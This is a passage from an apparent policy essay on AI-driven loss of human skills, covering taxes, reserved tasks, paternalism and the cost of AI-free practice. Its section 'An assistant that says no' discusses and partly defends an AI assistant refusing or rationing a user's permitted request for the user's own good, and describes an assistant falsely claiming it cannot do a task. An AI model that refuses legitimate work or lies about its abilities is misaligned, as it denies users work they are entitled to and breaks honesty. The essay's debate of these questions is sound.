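A levy on AI companies would avoid this. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) says the act would require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a federal trust fund. Letters of support collected in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say it would fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and help for people who lose their jobs. The paid work is the most relevant part, since it would give people practice.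 Classroom retraining has a weaker record. Workshift reports that Anthropic reviewed 56 randomised studies of job-training programmes, which cost about 13,000 dollars per person and on average raised employment by about 2 percentage points and earnings by 800 dollars a year. The review did not cover apprenticeships.

A government could also tax the use of AI directly. In the law firm example, a tax that added more than 2 to the cost of the AI would change the firm's decision just as a subsidy would. But the tax would also fall on a hospital that used AI to schedule appointments, where no skill worth protecting is at stake, and it could even fall on software that trains juniors.

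Economists who favour such taxes usually have other reasons for them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that a firm that automates a job saves the wage but leaves the worker with less to spend at other firms. It writes the loss as

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w,$$

where $w$ is the wage, $\eta$ is the share of lost income that the worker regains, and $\lambda$ reflects how much of the rest would have been spent at the affected firms. If $w$ is 100, $\eta$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss is 20. The paper proposes a tax to make firms take this loss into account. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, $\eta$ would be above 1 and the tax would become a subsidy for automation, even if the workers had lost valuable skills along the way. A tax set by this formula could therefore be much too high or too low to protect training.

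*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in mental work start to consider switching to manual jobs. This is closer to a concern about skill, but the model is about income and the incentive to work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites doubts about whether governments could define or administer taxes on automation, since companies can hide AI inside ordinary software. It also cites a study suggesting that South Korea's so-called robot tax, a change to a tax credit for investment in automation, might be a cost-effective way to create jobs. For preserving skills, a subsidy tied to an examination seems better than a tax, because it pays for the skills themselves.

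### Tasks and decisions reserved for people

An alternative to changing prices is to reserve a task, which means requiring by rule that a person perform it or make the decision. The simplest version is minimum staffing. California sets a minimum number of nurses for each type of hospital ward, and American airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit. Such rules guarantee some jobs in which people could learn, but they don't guarantee that anyone practises. The pilots in the simulator study described earlier worked under staffing rules, yet nearly all of them made navigational errors without the flight computer. A hospital could likewise put two radiologists on every night shift and have them spend it approving the AI's readings. Staffing rules also don't make anyone responsible for training, so hospitals could compete for the same few radiologists without training any more.

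Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company or government can still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

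Despite the word "solely", the right may still apply when an employer adds a person who just clicks "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to the housing officer from the first section, who in practice follows the score. European regulators also say that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

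Article 22 protects the applicant's agency better than it protects the officer's skill. Suppose a housing department rejects 10,000 applications a year and 2 percent of those applicants ask for a review. Those 200 cases would keep perhaps one or two officers in practice, and these officers would see only disputed rejections, never the applications the system wrongly approved. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap, because they don't require overseers to do any of the work unaided. A department could fill it by adding a random sample of ordinary applications to the reviewers' caseload.

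Unions can reserve work for people through their contracts. Under the agreement that Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material and studios can't make writers use AI. The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which gives newer writers places to learn. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Both contracts keep people doing the work, but unions negotiate mainly to protect their members' jobs and pay. A contract that protects current staff might lead an employer to stop hiring juniors, who aren't members yet.

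A law can reserve a task for people without protecting a skill worth keeping. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so an attendant has to do it. Lawmakers gave fire safety as a main reason, and the rule also helps drivers with disabilities and provides jobs. But none of the four reasons for protecting a skill applies. Nobody needs expert attendants in reserve for an emergency or to supervise the pumps, and few people would say that filling a tank is part of governing one's life or living well.

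New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol means fewer people practise filling a tank, because attendants do it for drivers. Some drivers there have never done it themselves. They can learn in a couple of minutes at a petrol station in Pennsylvania, which suggests that the skill doesn't need protection.

By the same standard, a law that reserved some scan readings for radiologists would be easier to defend, because a hospital may need the skill during an outage. The law would still have to require the radiologists to read the scans themselves. If it required only a signature, they would be rather like the petrol attendant, employed because the law requires it.

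### Keeping judgement in public bodies

If a ministry loses its skills, it has no rival that might take over. Vladimír Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's research service, argues in Social Europe that institutions consist largely of judgement that people build up over decades and pass on to their juniors. When AI makes the juniors seem unnecessary, a ministry can save money by not replacing them. It still delivers its reports on time, so nobody notices that it has stopped producing the next generation of experienced officials. The manager who saved the money has met a target, and nobody is accountable for what the ministry will be able to do without AI in five years.

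An earlier policy brief, *Preserving human agency in the age of AI* (Sucha, 2025), mainly emphasised emotional resilience. The newer article makes two proposals that are easier to turn into rules. One is a dependency index, based on regular tests of how well staff work with and without AI. The other is a boundary, fixed in advance, between tasks AI may take over and judgement it must not replace.

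The index would track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, but the gap alone can mislead. Suppose officials score 80 with AI and 70 without it. If a better system raises the first score to 95, the gap grows from 10 to 25 although nobody has lost skill. If both scores fall by 10, the gap stays the same although the staff have become worse. A ministry should therefore publish the unaided score as well. It should also report new recruits separately, because a few excellent veterans could hide how little juniors are learning.

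Some of the work is easy to test. Tax inspectors could examine old returns whose errors are already known, and forecasters could make predictions without AI and wait for the results. It is harder to test whether an official can tell which argument will persuade a minister. The ministry could give a team a day to prepare advice on an unfamiliar problem without AI, then have experienced officials from elsewhere grade it without knowing who wrote it. The graders would sometimes disagree, and their standards might slip over the years if they used AI too. Regrading a few old papers each year would reveal some of that drift.

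Small departments would also get noisy results. By the sample-size calculation in the previous section, a unit that tested 30 people one year and 30 different people a few years later could reliably detect only a large change, of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. Retesting the same people or pooling results from similar units would help. BCG describes a simpler practice at CNIL, the French data protection authority, where managers assess how well employees challenge AI output. That checks a useful skill, but it doesn't show whether employees could do the work themselves.

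Šucha illustrates the boundary with examples from science advice. AI can safely screen sources, sort incoming material and make forecasts that people check against reality each day. It should not draft the options in a minister's brief, because the wording affects what seems politically possible and no later result shows whether the draft was wrong. Asking whether errors would come to light is a sensible test, but source screening may fail it. If AI picks twenty studies out of two thousand and leaves out an important one, the official may never find out. The official would still write the options, but only from the evidence AI had selected.

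An auditor could check the boundary by using software logs and dated drafts to see who did the work. Officials could still consult a chatbot on their own phones, so the auditor might also ask a few of them to explain, without notes, why they had rejected the other options. For tasks assigned to AI, people could repeat a random sample by hand. If officials who screened one batch of sources in fifty kept finding important studies that AI had missed, the ministry would have grounds to move the boundary. Repeating the sample would also give junior officials some practice in judging evidence.

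## The objection that intervention is paternalistic

A ministry that makes its officials screen some sources by hand is telling adults how to work, but for the sake of the public they serve. If the government also ordered a novelist who works alone at home to write without AI every Friday, to preserve the novelist's talent, many people who accept the first rule would reject the second as paternalistic. This objection is awkward for anyone worried about enfeeblement, because intervention is meant to keep people able to run their own lives.

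### What makes a measure paternalistic

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for paternalistic action. A state or person must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, do so without their consent, and do so only because the interference will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. The order to the novelist meets all three. It would fail the second if the novelist had asked for it, and the third if the government only wanted to save electricity on Fridays.

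The word "only" is hard to apply, because governments often have several reasons for a law. Dworkin mentions a legislature that acts for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. One practical test is whether the measure would still be worth having if the person it applies to gained nothing from it. A rule that makes pilots practise manual flying passes this test, because passengers would want it even if it didn't benefit the pilots.

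A soft paternalist interferes with a choice only if it is uninformed or not fully voluntary, while a hard paternalist sometimes overrides informed and voluntary choices too. Dworkin separately distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only people's means, from strong ones, who also correct their ends. Suppose a man wants to learn Spanish but has a chatbot do all his exercises. A weak paternalist might block the chatbot's answers because relying on them keeps him from learning, while a strong paternalist might block them even if he wanted only the certificate, believing that he should want to learn the language.

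### Which measures the objection reaches

The objection to intervention runs as follows:

1. The measure restricts an adult's choice to delegate to AI.
2. It does so for that adult's own good.
3. A state may not restrict a competent adult's choices for the adult's own good.
4. So the state may not adopt the measure.

Most of the measures discussed so far escape because one of the first two premises is false of them.

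| Measure | Does it restrict an adult's choice to delegate? | Is it for that adult's own good? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying practice for pilots | Yes | No; it protects passengers |
| No chatbots in primary school | No; the pupils are children | Yes, for the children |
| Hints before full answers | Barely; the answer takes one more message | Yes |
| Subsidies for training juniors | No; firms and trainees can decline | Only partly; clients and later employers gain too |
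| No sentencing by AI | Yes, the judge's | No; it protects defendants |
| A weekly AI-free day for novelists | Yes | Yes |

The third premise comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill exempted children from this principle. He wanted the state to require an education for every child and to check it with yearly examinations, so that acquiring and retaining a minimum of general knowledge became "virtually compulsory". A father whose child couldn't read might have to pay a fine. Supervised examinations without AI would fit this scheme quite well, though Mill also feared that a state that ran all the schools would mould everyone alike.

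Rules for AI products can be paternalistic even if they bind companies instead of users. Dworkin calls it impure paternalism when a state restricts one group to protect another from its own choices, as when it stops manufacturers from making cigarettes to protect smokers. Mill likewise thought that bans on selling a product infringe the liberty of the buyer. A law that forbade chatbots to write whole chapters would therefore restrict the novelist, even if only the AI company could break it. A default setting that makes a chatbot give hints first avoids the objection because it restricts users so little.

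The objection applies less clearly to taxes. Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differed from prohibition only in degree. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a version of Mill's principle, but Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's ban on paternalism covers the criminal law and not taxation. On Feinberg's view, a government may tax cigarettes partly for smokers' own good. He might therefore accept a tax on AI subscriptions meant to keep subscribers sharp, which Mill would consider wrong.

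An employer's AI-free day also differs from the novelist's because the employer wants staff who can cope when the system fails, and the staff accepted its authority over their work when they took the job. The novelist has no employer, patients or passengers. The objection therefore doesn't defeat most of the measures, but it does apply to those aimed at adults' private habits, where Russell expects much of the loss to happen.

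### Whether private delegation harms others

The novelist's habits may be less private than they look. According to Russell's commons argument, each person who stops learning adds a little to a loss that everybody suffers. Mill accepted that society may compel people to do some things for others, such as giving evidence in court and bearing a fair share of the common defence. If a society needs people who can work without AI, staying in practice might be a similar duty.

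The comparison with defence is a weaker argument for compulsion than it seems, because a backup needs only enough people, and a government could pay volunteers, as most armies do. Mill also warned that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so, and that punishing people for failing to prevent an evil should be the exception. He would leave ordinary drunkenness alone but penalise someone who got drunk again after a conviction for drunken violence. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who must be able to operate during an outage can have a duty to practise, but a novelist whose prose declines wrongs nobody. Counting a tiny effect on the national stock of talent as harm would also allow a government to order people to watch less television.

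The case for protecting the skills of citizenship is harder to dismiss, because every adult can vote and a few volunteers can't maintain those skills for everyone else. Mill argued that governments should leave work such as jury service and local government to citizens, even where officials would do it better, partly because it strengthens people's faculties and exercises their judgement. A town could follow this advice and let a panel of residents decide where to build a road, even if AI would choose faster and somewhat better. That would protect agency without restricting anyone's private use of AI.

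### Whether people may give up their freedom

In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that interference usually does people more harm than good, which gives only a presumption against it. The second is that choosing for oneself has an absolute value. Dworkin thinks even the second argument allows some paternalism, and Mill's discussion of slavery suggests why.

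Mill thought the law should not enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. We normally respect a voluntary choice out of regard for the person's liberty, but this choice ends that liberty. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". A defender of intervention can make the same argument about people who let AI run their lives until they can no longer do so themselves. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarises Dworkin's similar conclusion that a restriction may be justified if it heightens someone's ability to lead a rationally ordered life.

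Chatbot users can stop whenever they like, unlike someone who has agreed to become a slave. The comparison would be much closer if heavy delegation left people permanently unable to decide for themselves, but hardly anyone has tested whether even much smaller losses last. It would also apply only to the loss of general abilities such as planning and judgement, because a novelist who can no longer write good dialogue is still free.

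Mill's exception also concerns what courts should enforce, so it gives the state no power to make free people exercise their freedom. The closest rule for AI would cancel contracts that people can't leave. If someone signed over their money, appointments and correspondence to an AI service for ten years, with no right to withdraw, a court that refused to enforce the agreement would be following Mill quite closely. Feinberg might object even to that, since on Arneson's account he lets people voluntarily waive almost all their future freedom.

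### Choices that rest on a mistake

Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism. According to Arneson, Feinberg counts a choice as less than fully voluntary if the person is under duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or hasn't considered the matter carefully. How voluntary the choice must be depends on how large and irreversible the harm is.

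Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how AI affects their ability. In the Turkish classroom experiment, students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored lower on the test but did not think they had learned less. Students with the AI tutor thought it had improved their test results when it had not. The airline pilots who overrated their flying made much the same mistake, though with older automation.

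The daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues followed lost little confidence after serious failures. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and learned ten hours before the meeting that it couldn't produce one. She kept using it, and said AI had raised her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80 percent. She may well have been right about what she could do with AI, but Beacock and colleagues didn't test what anyone could do without it, and they caution that feeling more capable may not translate into lasting ability.

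However, many of these users seemed to know the risk and think it worth taking, like smokers who have read the warning on the packet. A soft paternalist must let people continue when they have made an informed choice.

Soft paternalism therefore mainly supports informing people. Mill would have required sellers to label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is dangerous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Similarly, a company could be required to show its users how people like them perform once the AI is taken away, or to offer them a short test of their own. Feinberg also allows the state to step in briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A chatbot would be making a similar check if it asked whether the user wanted to learn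 the material or just get it done.

The sliding scale is harder to apply to repeated choices than to a single bridge crossing. Copying one answer does almost no harm, so people need hardly any thought for the choice to be voluntary enough. People who copy a thousand might lose a skill they care about, and they may never have considered those choices together. It is unclear whether a soft paternalist should assess each choice or the whole series. A monthly summary would at least let users see the pattern, such as asking for the full solution to nine problems in ten, and decide whether they mind.

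Later regret doesn't settle whether intervention is justified. Arneson describes young people who take up smoking because it looks stylish, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. On Feinberg's view, their choice should still be respected, because the present self has authority over the future one. A government therefore can't justify an AI-free Friday on this view by predicting that a novelist will be grateful for it at sixty.

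Arneson thinks this gives the right to choose too much weight. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every detail of life are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law hardly reduces anyone's control over their life. Arneson argues that the state should interfere when the benefit to the person is large enough and the interference slight enough, and he calls an absolute ban on paternalism "fanaticism". His view seems right, and it would let a government require some friction in AI products even for adults who know what they are doing. But weighing the benefit against the interference requires knowing how large the benefit is. We can count the people who survive crashes wearing seat belts, whereas for adults who delegate their writing to AI, nobody has measured much beyond a few sessions.

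### People who ask to be bound

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. His crew did not act paternalistically, at least by Dworkin's definition, because he had consented. People who fear they will give in to the temptation to use a chatbot could also restrict themselves in advance. A government could require AI companies to offer a setting that stops the chatbot from writing essays for a month, say, and that users can't switch off on impulse.

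Such commitments can work through inertia. Dworkin describes a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to save part of their future pay rises, which is easier than giving up money they already receive. A translator might similarly find it easier to promise to do a quarter of next year's work without AI than to start now.

A user who asked a chatbot last month not to write their essays may now demand one that is due at nine, and it isn't obvious that the earlier wish should win. Feinberg would say it can, since people may bind their future selves. Mill was warier, and doubted that people should ever lose all liberty to back out of a contract, unless it was about money. Making the user wait a day or two before the restriction lifts would be a reasonable compromise, because it would block an impulsive request but still allow a considered change of mind.

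These settings also help only the people who choose them. Some people would practise more if their rivals did too, but would be at a disadvantage if they alone slowed down. Mill discussed a similar problem in *Principles of Political Economy*. Factory workers might all prefer a nine-hour day at nearly the same pay, yet each would gain by working ten hours while the others stopped at nine. A law could give them the shorter day they all preferred.

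Suppose 80 of a city's 100 freelance translators would like a rule that everyone do a fifth of their work without AI. For those 80, the rule is a precommitment. The other 20 never agreed to it. Because it binds them for their colleagues' sake, it isn't paternalistic towards them, but it may be unfair to them and to clients, who would have to pay more for slower work. A vote among translators would be better evidence of what they want than an official's guess, but those who lost still wouldn't have consented to the rule.

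### Nudges and outright coercion

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism avoids much of the objection by leaving every option open. A firm that enrols its workers in a pension unless they opt out makes saving more likely, but anyone can still refuse. Thaler and Sunstein add that somebody has to choose a starting point. A chatbot must open with either a hint or an answer, so the company that designed it influences users either way.

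By Dworkin's definition, many nudges aren't paternalistic, because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty. He writes that replacing "paternalism" with "benevolence" in the name "libertarian paternalism" would lose little. Critics also object that a nudge may work without people noticing and may exploit a flaw in their thinking. The first problem is fairly easy to fix by telling people about the nudge. In a study of choices about end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

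The second complaint is more troubling here. Workers who stay in a pension out of inertia don't learn to think about their savings, and Dworkin suggests that the good result may even reinforce the habit of not thinking about them. A hint-first default also relies on inertia, since it works on people who can't be bothered to ask again, but they have to do some thinking to use the hint. That makes it a better nudge than most for preserving agency. A default that silently chose when a user should practise would protect the skill but would not exercise the user's judgement.

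Because nudges are gentle, they are also easy to ignore. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), Sarah Conly uses the same research on bad decisions to defend coercion. If people predictably fail to reach their own goals, she thinks that letting them fail shows them little respect, and that the state may force them to take the better means. Her argument is only about means, so it doesn't justify officials deciding what people should want. She would allow coercion only if it serves people's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way to get the result.

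A law requiring an AI-free Friday for novelists would be hard to justify under any of the four conditions. Delegating to AI may best serve a novelist who wants to publish six thrillers a year but not one who wants to become a better stylist, and a general law would apply to both. No one has tested such a rule, so we don't know whether it works or what good it would do. Milder measures, such as the feedback messages that Maier and colleagues tested, might work as well.

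Conly's argument could justify stronger rules if the evidence improved, as it did for tobacco. Even then, coercion would have a drawback that matters more here than with cigarettes, because deciding what to delegate is itself an exercise of agency. If the state made that decision for people, they might keep their skill at writing but get less practice at running their own lives.

### Whether the state may promote good lives

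The replies so far have tried to respect people's own aims. Perfectionists instead hold that a state may help people lead good lives, even if those people have different ideas of what a good life is. The best-known modern version is Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thinks that an autonomous life takes suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of worthwhile options and freedom from coercion and manipulation. A government could therefore fail its citizens without interfering with them, by letting their abilities decay. But because coercion itself reduces autonomy, Raz prefers the state to promote the good in other ways. On this view, it could fund writing workshops and public libraries much more readily than it could ban AI one day a week.

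In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong rejects even the workshops, or at least this reason for them. Citizens reasonably disagree about what makes a life good, and Quong thinks the state should justify its power only with reasons that all of them could accept. He also argues that a subsidy can be paternalistic even though it forces nobody to use it. If a government gives people a 300-euro voucher for a writing course when they would rather have the cash, it presumably doubts that they would spend the money well, and Quong thinks that negative judgement is what makes an act paternalistic.

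Under this definition the objection applies to more interventions than the table above suggests. It still doesn't apply to a subsidy for training junior lawyers, which addresses the risk that rivals will poach them and implies nothing about the juniors' judgement. A state that is neutral in Quong's sense can also protect many skills without taking sides about the good life. People need to read, reason and understand a contract whether they hope to become monks or hedge fund managers, and citizens need some of these skills to take part in politics. But such a state can't protect a capacity on Ferdman's list of human capacities merely because exercising it is part of flourishing.

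Ferdman would reply that delegation is hardly a free individual choice when every device offers to do the thinking and few people can resist by willpower alone. This is a good reason to look at products and workplaces instead of blaming users, but it doesn't by itself show that the state may override anyone's choices. People who regret giving in to the chatbot can be helped on their own terms, for example with the lock described above. To restrict people who are content to give in, for their own good, a government would have to rely on the perfectionist claim that they are missing something valuable.

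Ferdman argues that we learn to value a capacity by practising it, so people who have developed it only slightly can't appreciate what mastery is like. Their contentment may therefore be poor evidence that they are missing nothing. This argument has some force, especially for people who have never written anything without AI. But nearly all of us are in the same position with the harp, Latin and competitive chess. The argument is a reason for schools to let children try many things. Applying it to adults would give the state far too much power.

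Mill offers a narrower reason to regulate the surroundings. Sellers of alcohol profit when customers drink too much, and he called this interest "a real evil" that could justify restrictions that would otherwise infringe liberty. An AI company that earns more when people delegate more has a similar interest. Following Mill, a regulator might stop the company's chatbot from ending every reply with an offer to do the next step. But Mill would not have let the regulator ration the product. He opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because this treated working people as children and inconvenienced everyone because of a few. A daily quota on adults' chatbot use has the same faults.

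### Whether public worry amounts to consent

If most people wanted protection from AI, a government could say it was only doing what they asked. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 American adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2025. Fifty-one percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and another 31 percent were somewhat concerned. Only 21 percent were extremely or very concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI. Concern about lost ability was not just older people's worry about the young, since it was more common among adults under 30 than among those aged 65 and over (57 percent against 46 percent).

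People also raised the subject in their own words. The 57 percent who rated AI's risks to society as high most often explained that AI erodes human abilities and connections. About 27 percent of them gave this reason, or about 15 percent of all adults.

But people who worry about AI's effect on human abilities don't necessarily consent to intervention. Kennedy and colleagues asked about people's abilities in general, so respondents may have had their neighbours or their children in mind. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone would accept a practice rule or a tax. In the same survey, 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks, though only 13 percent would let it help a lot. Also, 61 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. That could support a law against unwanted AI features, but it could also count against an order to stop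 using AI on Fridays, which would reduce their control.

Americans also do not seem eager for the government to decide. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone can fear losing their abilities and still not want the government or companies to supervise them.

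Even if a survey asked about a specific rule, majority support wouldn't mean that the people who opposed it had consented. A majority can give a law democratic authority, but Mill wrote *On Liberty* largely because he feared how majorities would use that authority. Public institutions are different because citizens have to run them jointly. Kennedy and colleagues found that 60 percent of respondents wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27 percent accepted at least a small role. If a parliament reserved those decisions for people, it would be settling how a shared institution works, and the minority would remain free to consult a chatbot about their own affairs.

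If half the public is highly concerned about losing abilities, as the survey suggests, some people would probably also want voluntary measures. Companies and governments could offer binding practice settings and unaided tests, and count how many people choose them. That count would be much better evidence of what people want for themselves than their answers about society.

### An assistant that says no

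Dworkin's broad sense of paternalism covers institutions and individuals as well as the state. An AI assistant could be paternalistic in this sense without any law, for example if a user asks for a finished cover letter and the assistant refuses on the grounds that the user would benefit from writing it.

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares such systems to caregivers. Sometimes the most caring thing a parent can do is refuse a request. Fiction has examples of harm from both refusing and indulging people. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", an automated house grants two children's every desire until they can't imagine tying their own shoes, and their play turns violent. Christian suggests several grounds on which a carer might refuse a request, but some are much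 weaker than others when the person is a competent adult.

A carer may act on their own goals. These can justify refusing to help someone build a bomb, but they have nothing to do with the user's good. A carer may act for the sake of a person's future self, who will be grateful, but Feinberg's account of the young smokers rules out future gratitude as a reason to override an adult. A carer may put a person's higher purposes ahead of a passing impulse. This ground is the most promising because it appeals to something the user wants, but an assistant often has to ask what that is. Finally, a carer may rely on an objective idea of well-being. An assistant that did so would be a strong paternalist, and it would apply its makers' view of the good life to millions of people at once.

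The comparison with parents also assumes an authority that an AI company doesn't have. Feinberg's *Legal Paternalism* describes how parents justify interfering on the ground that "daddy knows best", and how legal paternalism seems to extend this to the state. A parent knows the child well and is responsible for them, whereas an assistant may know only that a user wants a cover letter by noon. In Christian's view, true care also empowers people to manage without the carer. Parents hope their children will reach that point, but a company that sells subscriptions loses a customer when a user does.

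A private refusal usually restricts people less than a law. The user can open another chatbot or complain to the company. This defence would weaken if a few companies supplied nearly all assistants and adopted the same policy, or if an employer allowed only one. Rousse, who builds on Christian's comparison, accepts that a carer may act against someone's immediate preferences to develop their autonomy, but says ethical care must respect autonomy, remain accountable and avoid domination. In practice, users should at least be able to find out why an assistant refused and to overrule it in matters that concern only themselves.

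The intervention also needs to be honest. An assistant that could write a user's application letter but claims it can't is telling what Dworkin calls a paternalistic lie. The lie makes an option harder to take and hides the obstacle, so the user can't argue with the decision or go elsewhere. An open refusal avoids this, and a conditional one is better still. The assistant could remind the user that they asked last week for practice at writing applications, offer a first sentence to work from, and write the whole letter if they ask again.

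## The objection that intervention costs too much

An assistant that offers a first sentence instead of a whole letter takes a few more minutes of its user's time. A law that made every office work without AI one day a week would be a far greater burden, and people who see nothing paternalistic in it may still object to that burden. People would produce less. Patients and clients might get worse results from someone working without the best tool, and somebody would have to run the tests and keep the records. Firms could lose business to rivals in countries with no such rule. People who need AI to do their jobs at all, including some disabled people, could lose much more than their colleagues.

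### Lost output

Suppose a worker produces 1 unit an hour unaided and $m$ units with AI, and a rule makes a share $s$ of working time unaided. Average output falls from $m$ to $s + (1-s)m$, so the proportion lost is

$$\frac{m - [s + (1-s)m]}{m} = s\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

One AI-free day a week ($s = 0.2$) reduces output by 10 percent if AI doubles what people produce, and by 16 percent if AI multiplies it by five. The loss rises as AI improves but never exceeds $s$, because at worst the unaided time produces nothing. The figure of 4 percent in *The enrichment paradox* would be right only if AI raised output by a quarter.

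An office could lower the cost by having staff practise the tasks that AI speeds up least. But people are also least tempted to delegate those tasks, so practising them would do less good. The formula also holds only if the AI stands idle while the person practises. If radiologists record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, the hospital loses only their time. The more work AI can do alone, the more often employers could arrange practice this way.

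Running the tests adds to the cost, though probably not by much for a large employer. If the six reserve radiologists in the earlier example each spent half a day on a test twice a year, the tests would take six working days a year in total, plus the time needed to choose and mark the scans. A clinic with one radiologist would need the same materials for a single person, so small employers should share a test.

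### What practice has to save

An employer can treat practice as an insurance premium. If AI fails in a given year with probability $p$, and retained skill saves $V$ years' worth of normal output each time, the practice pays for itself when

$$pV > s\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Suppose AI fails once a decade on average, so $p = 0.1$. A rule that reduces output by 10 percent is then worthwhile only if retained skill saves more than a year's output per failure. If people practise without AI for 1 percent of their time and AI multiplies output by five, output falls by 0.8 percent, and the rule is worthwhile if retained skill saves about a month's output per failure.

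Saving even a month's output takes a long outage. While the AI is down, practised workers produce only $1/m$ of what they normally would, so to save $V$ years of normal output they need an outage of at least $mV$ years, even if unpractised colleagues would produce nothing.

| Share of time unaided | AI multiplies output by | Yearly cost | Output to be saved per failure | Outage needed to save it |
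|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20% | 5 | 16% | 1.6 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 2 | 0.5% | 18 days | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 5 | 0.8% | 29 days | 5 months |

Known outages have been much shorter. On the afternoon of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all failed for a few hours. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini*, a Slovenian news report, says that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. In November, Microsoft's office software went down for just under 24 hours, with problems in at least 74 countries and territories (Hardy, 2026, *Did AI break the internet this month?*). The outage also interrupted Copilot, the company's AI assistant (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

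Disruptions seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla, an internet measurement company, counted the days when complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Four AI services had a combined 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude had 39 of the 51, and some of the rise may reflect more users. But operators can often fix these problems quickly. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that only about 28 percent needed an urgent software fix. In many of the others, redirecting traffic or adding capacity was enough.

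A short record can't rule out a rare long failure, such as one caused by a war or a cyberattack. The September outages also show that a second supplier may fail at the same time as the first. Still, judged by output alone, practice is a poor safeguard against outages. If AI multiplies output by five, each day of practising without it loses four times what a practised worker could produce in a day-long outage.

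The insurance argument is much stronger where a brief failure does far more harm than the lost output alone, as in an emergency department or a power company's control room. Preventing a few hours of failure there may be worth more than a month's ordinary output, which easily justifies a drill.

An organisation can also divide the same amount of practice differently among its workers. Having everyone practise for 1 percent of their time takes as many hours as having one worker in twenty practise for 20 percent. Brief practice for everyone shows them all what to do in an outage but, on the model of practice and forgetting, hardly maintains anyone's skill. Concentrating the practice has a better chance of keeping a few people competent. Hospitals and power companies could sensibly combine a short drill for everyone with a practised reserve. Extending the reserve's weekly practice to the whole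 economy would cost about twenty times as much, mostly for workers nobody would need in an emergency.

The sum leaves out several benefits. Skilled people can catch errors while the AI is running, and they can teach the next generation. An organisation that could manage without its AI supplier can more easily refuse a price rise. Practice may also help people run their own lives and find their work satisfying. People also reasonably pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because a disaster hurts more than a series of small premiums. A defender of one AI-free day a week for everyone would have to show that these benefits together are worth at least a tenth of what people produce.

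### Withholding a better tool

A missed cancer is harder to accept than lost output. If AI helps doctors find dangerous growths, a rule that makes them work without it puts today's patients at risk for the sake of later ones. Colonoscopy is a good case for judging how serious this risk is, because many randomised trials have tested AI in it.

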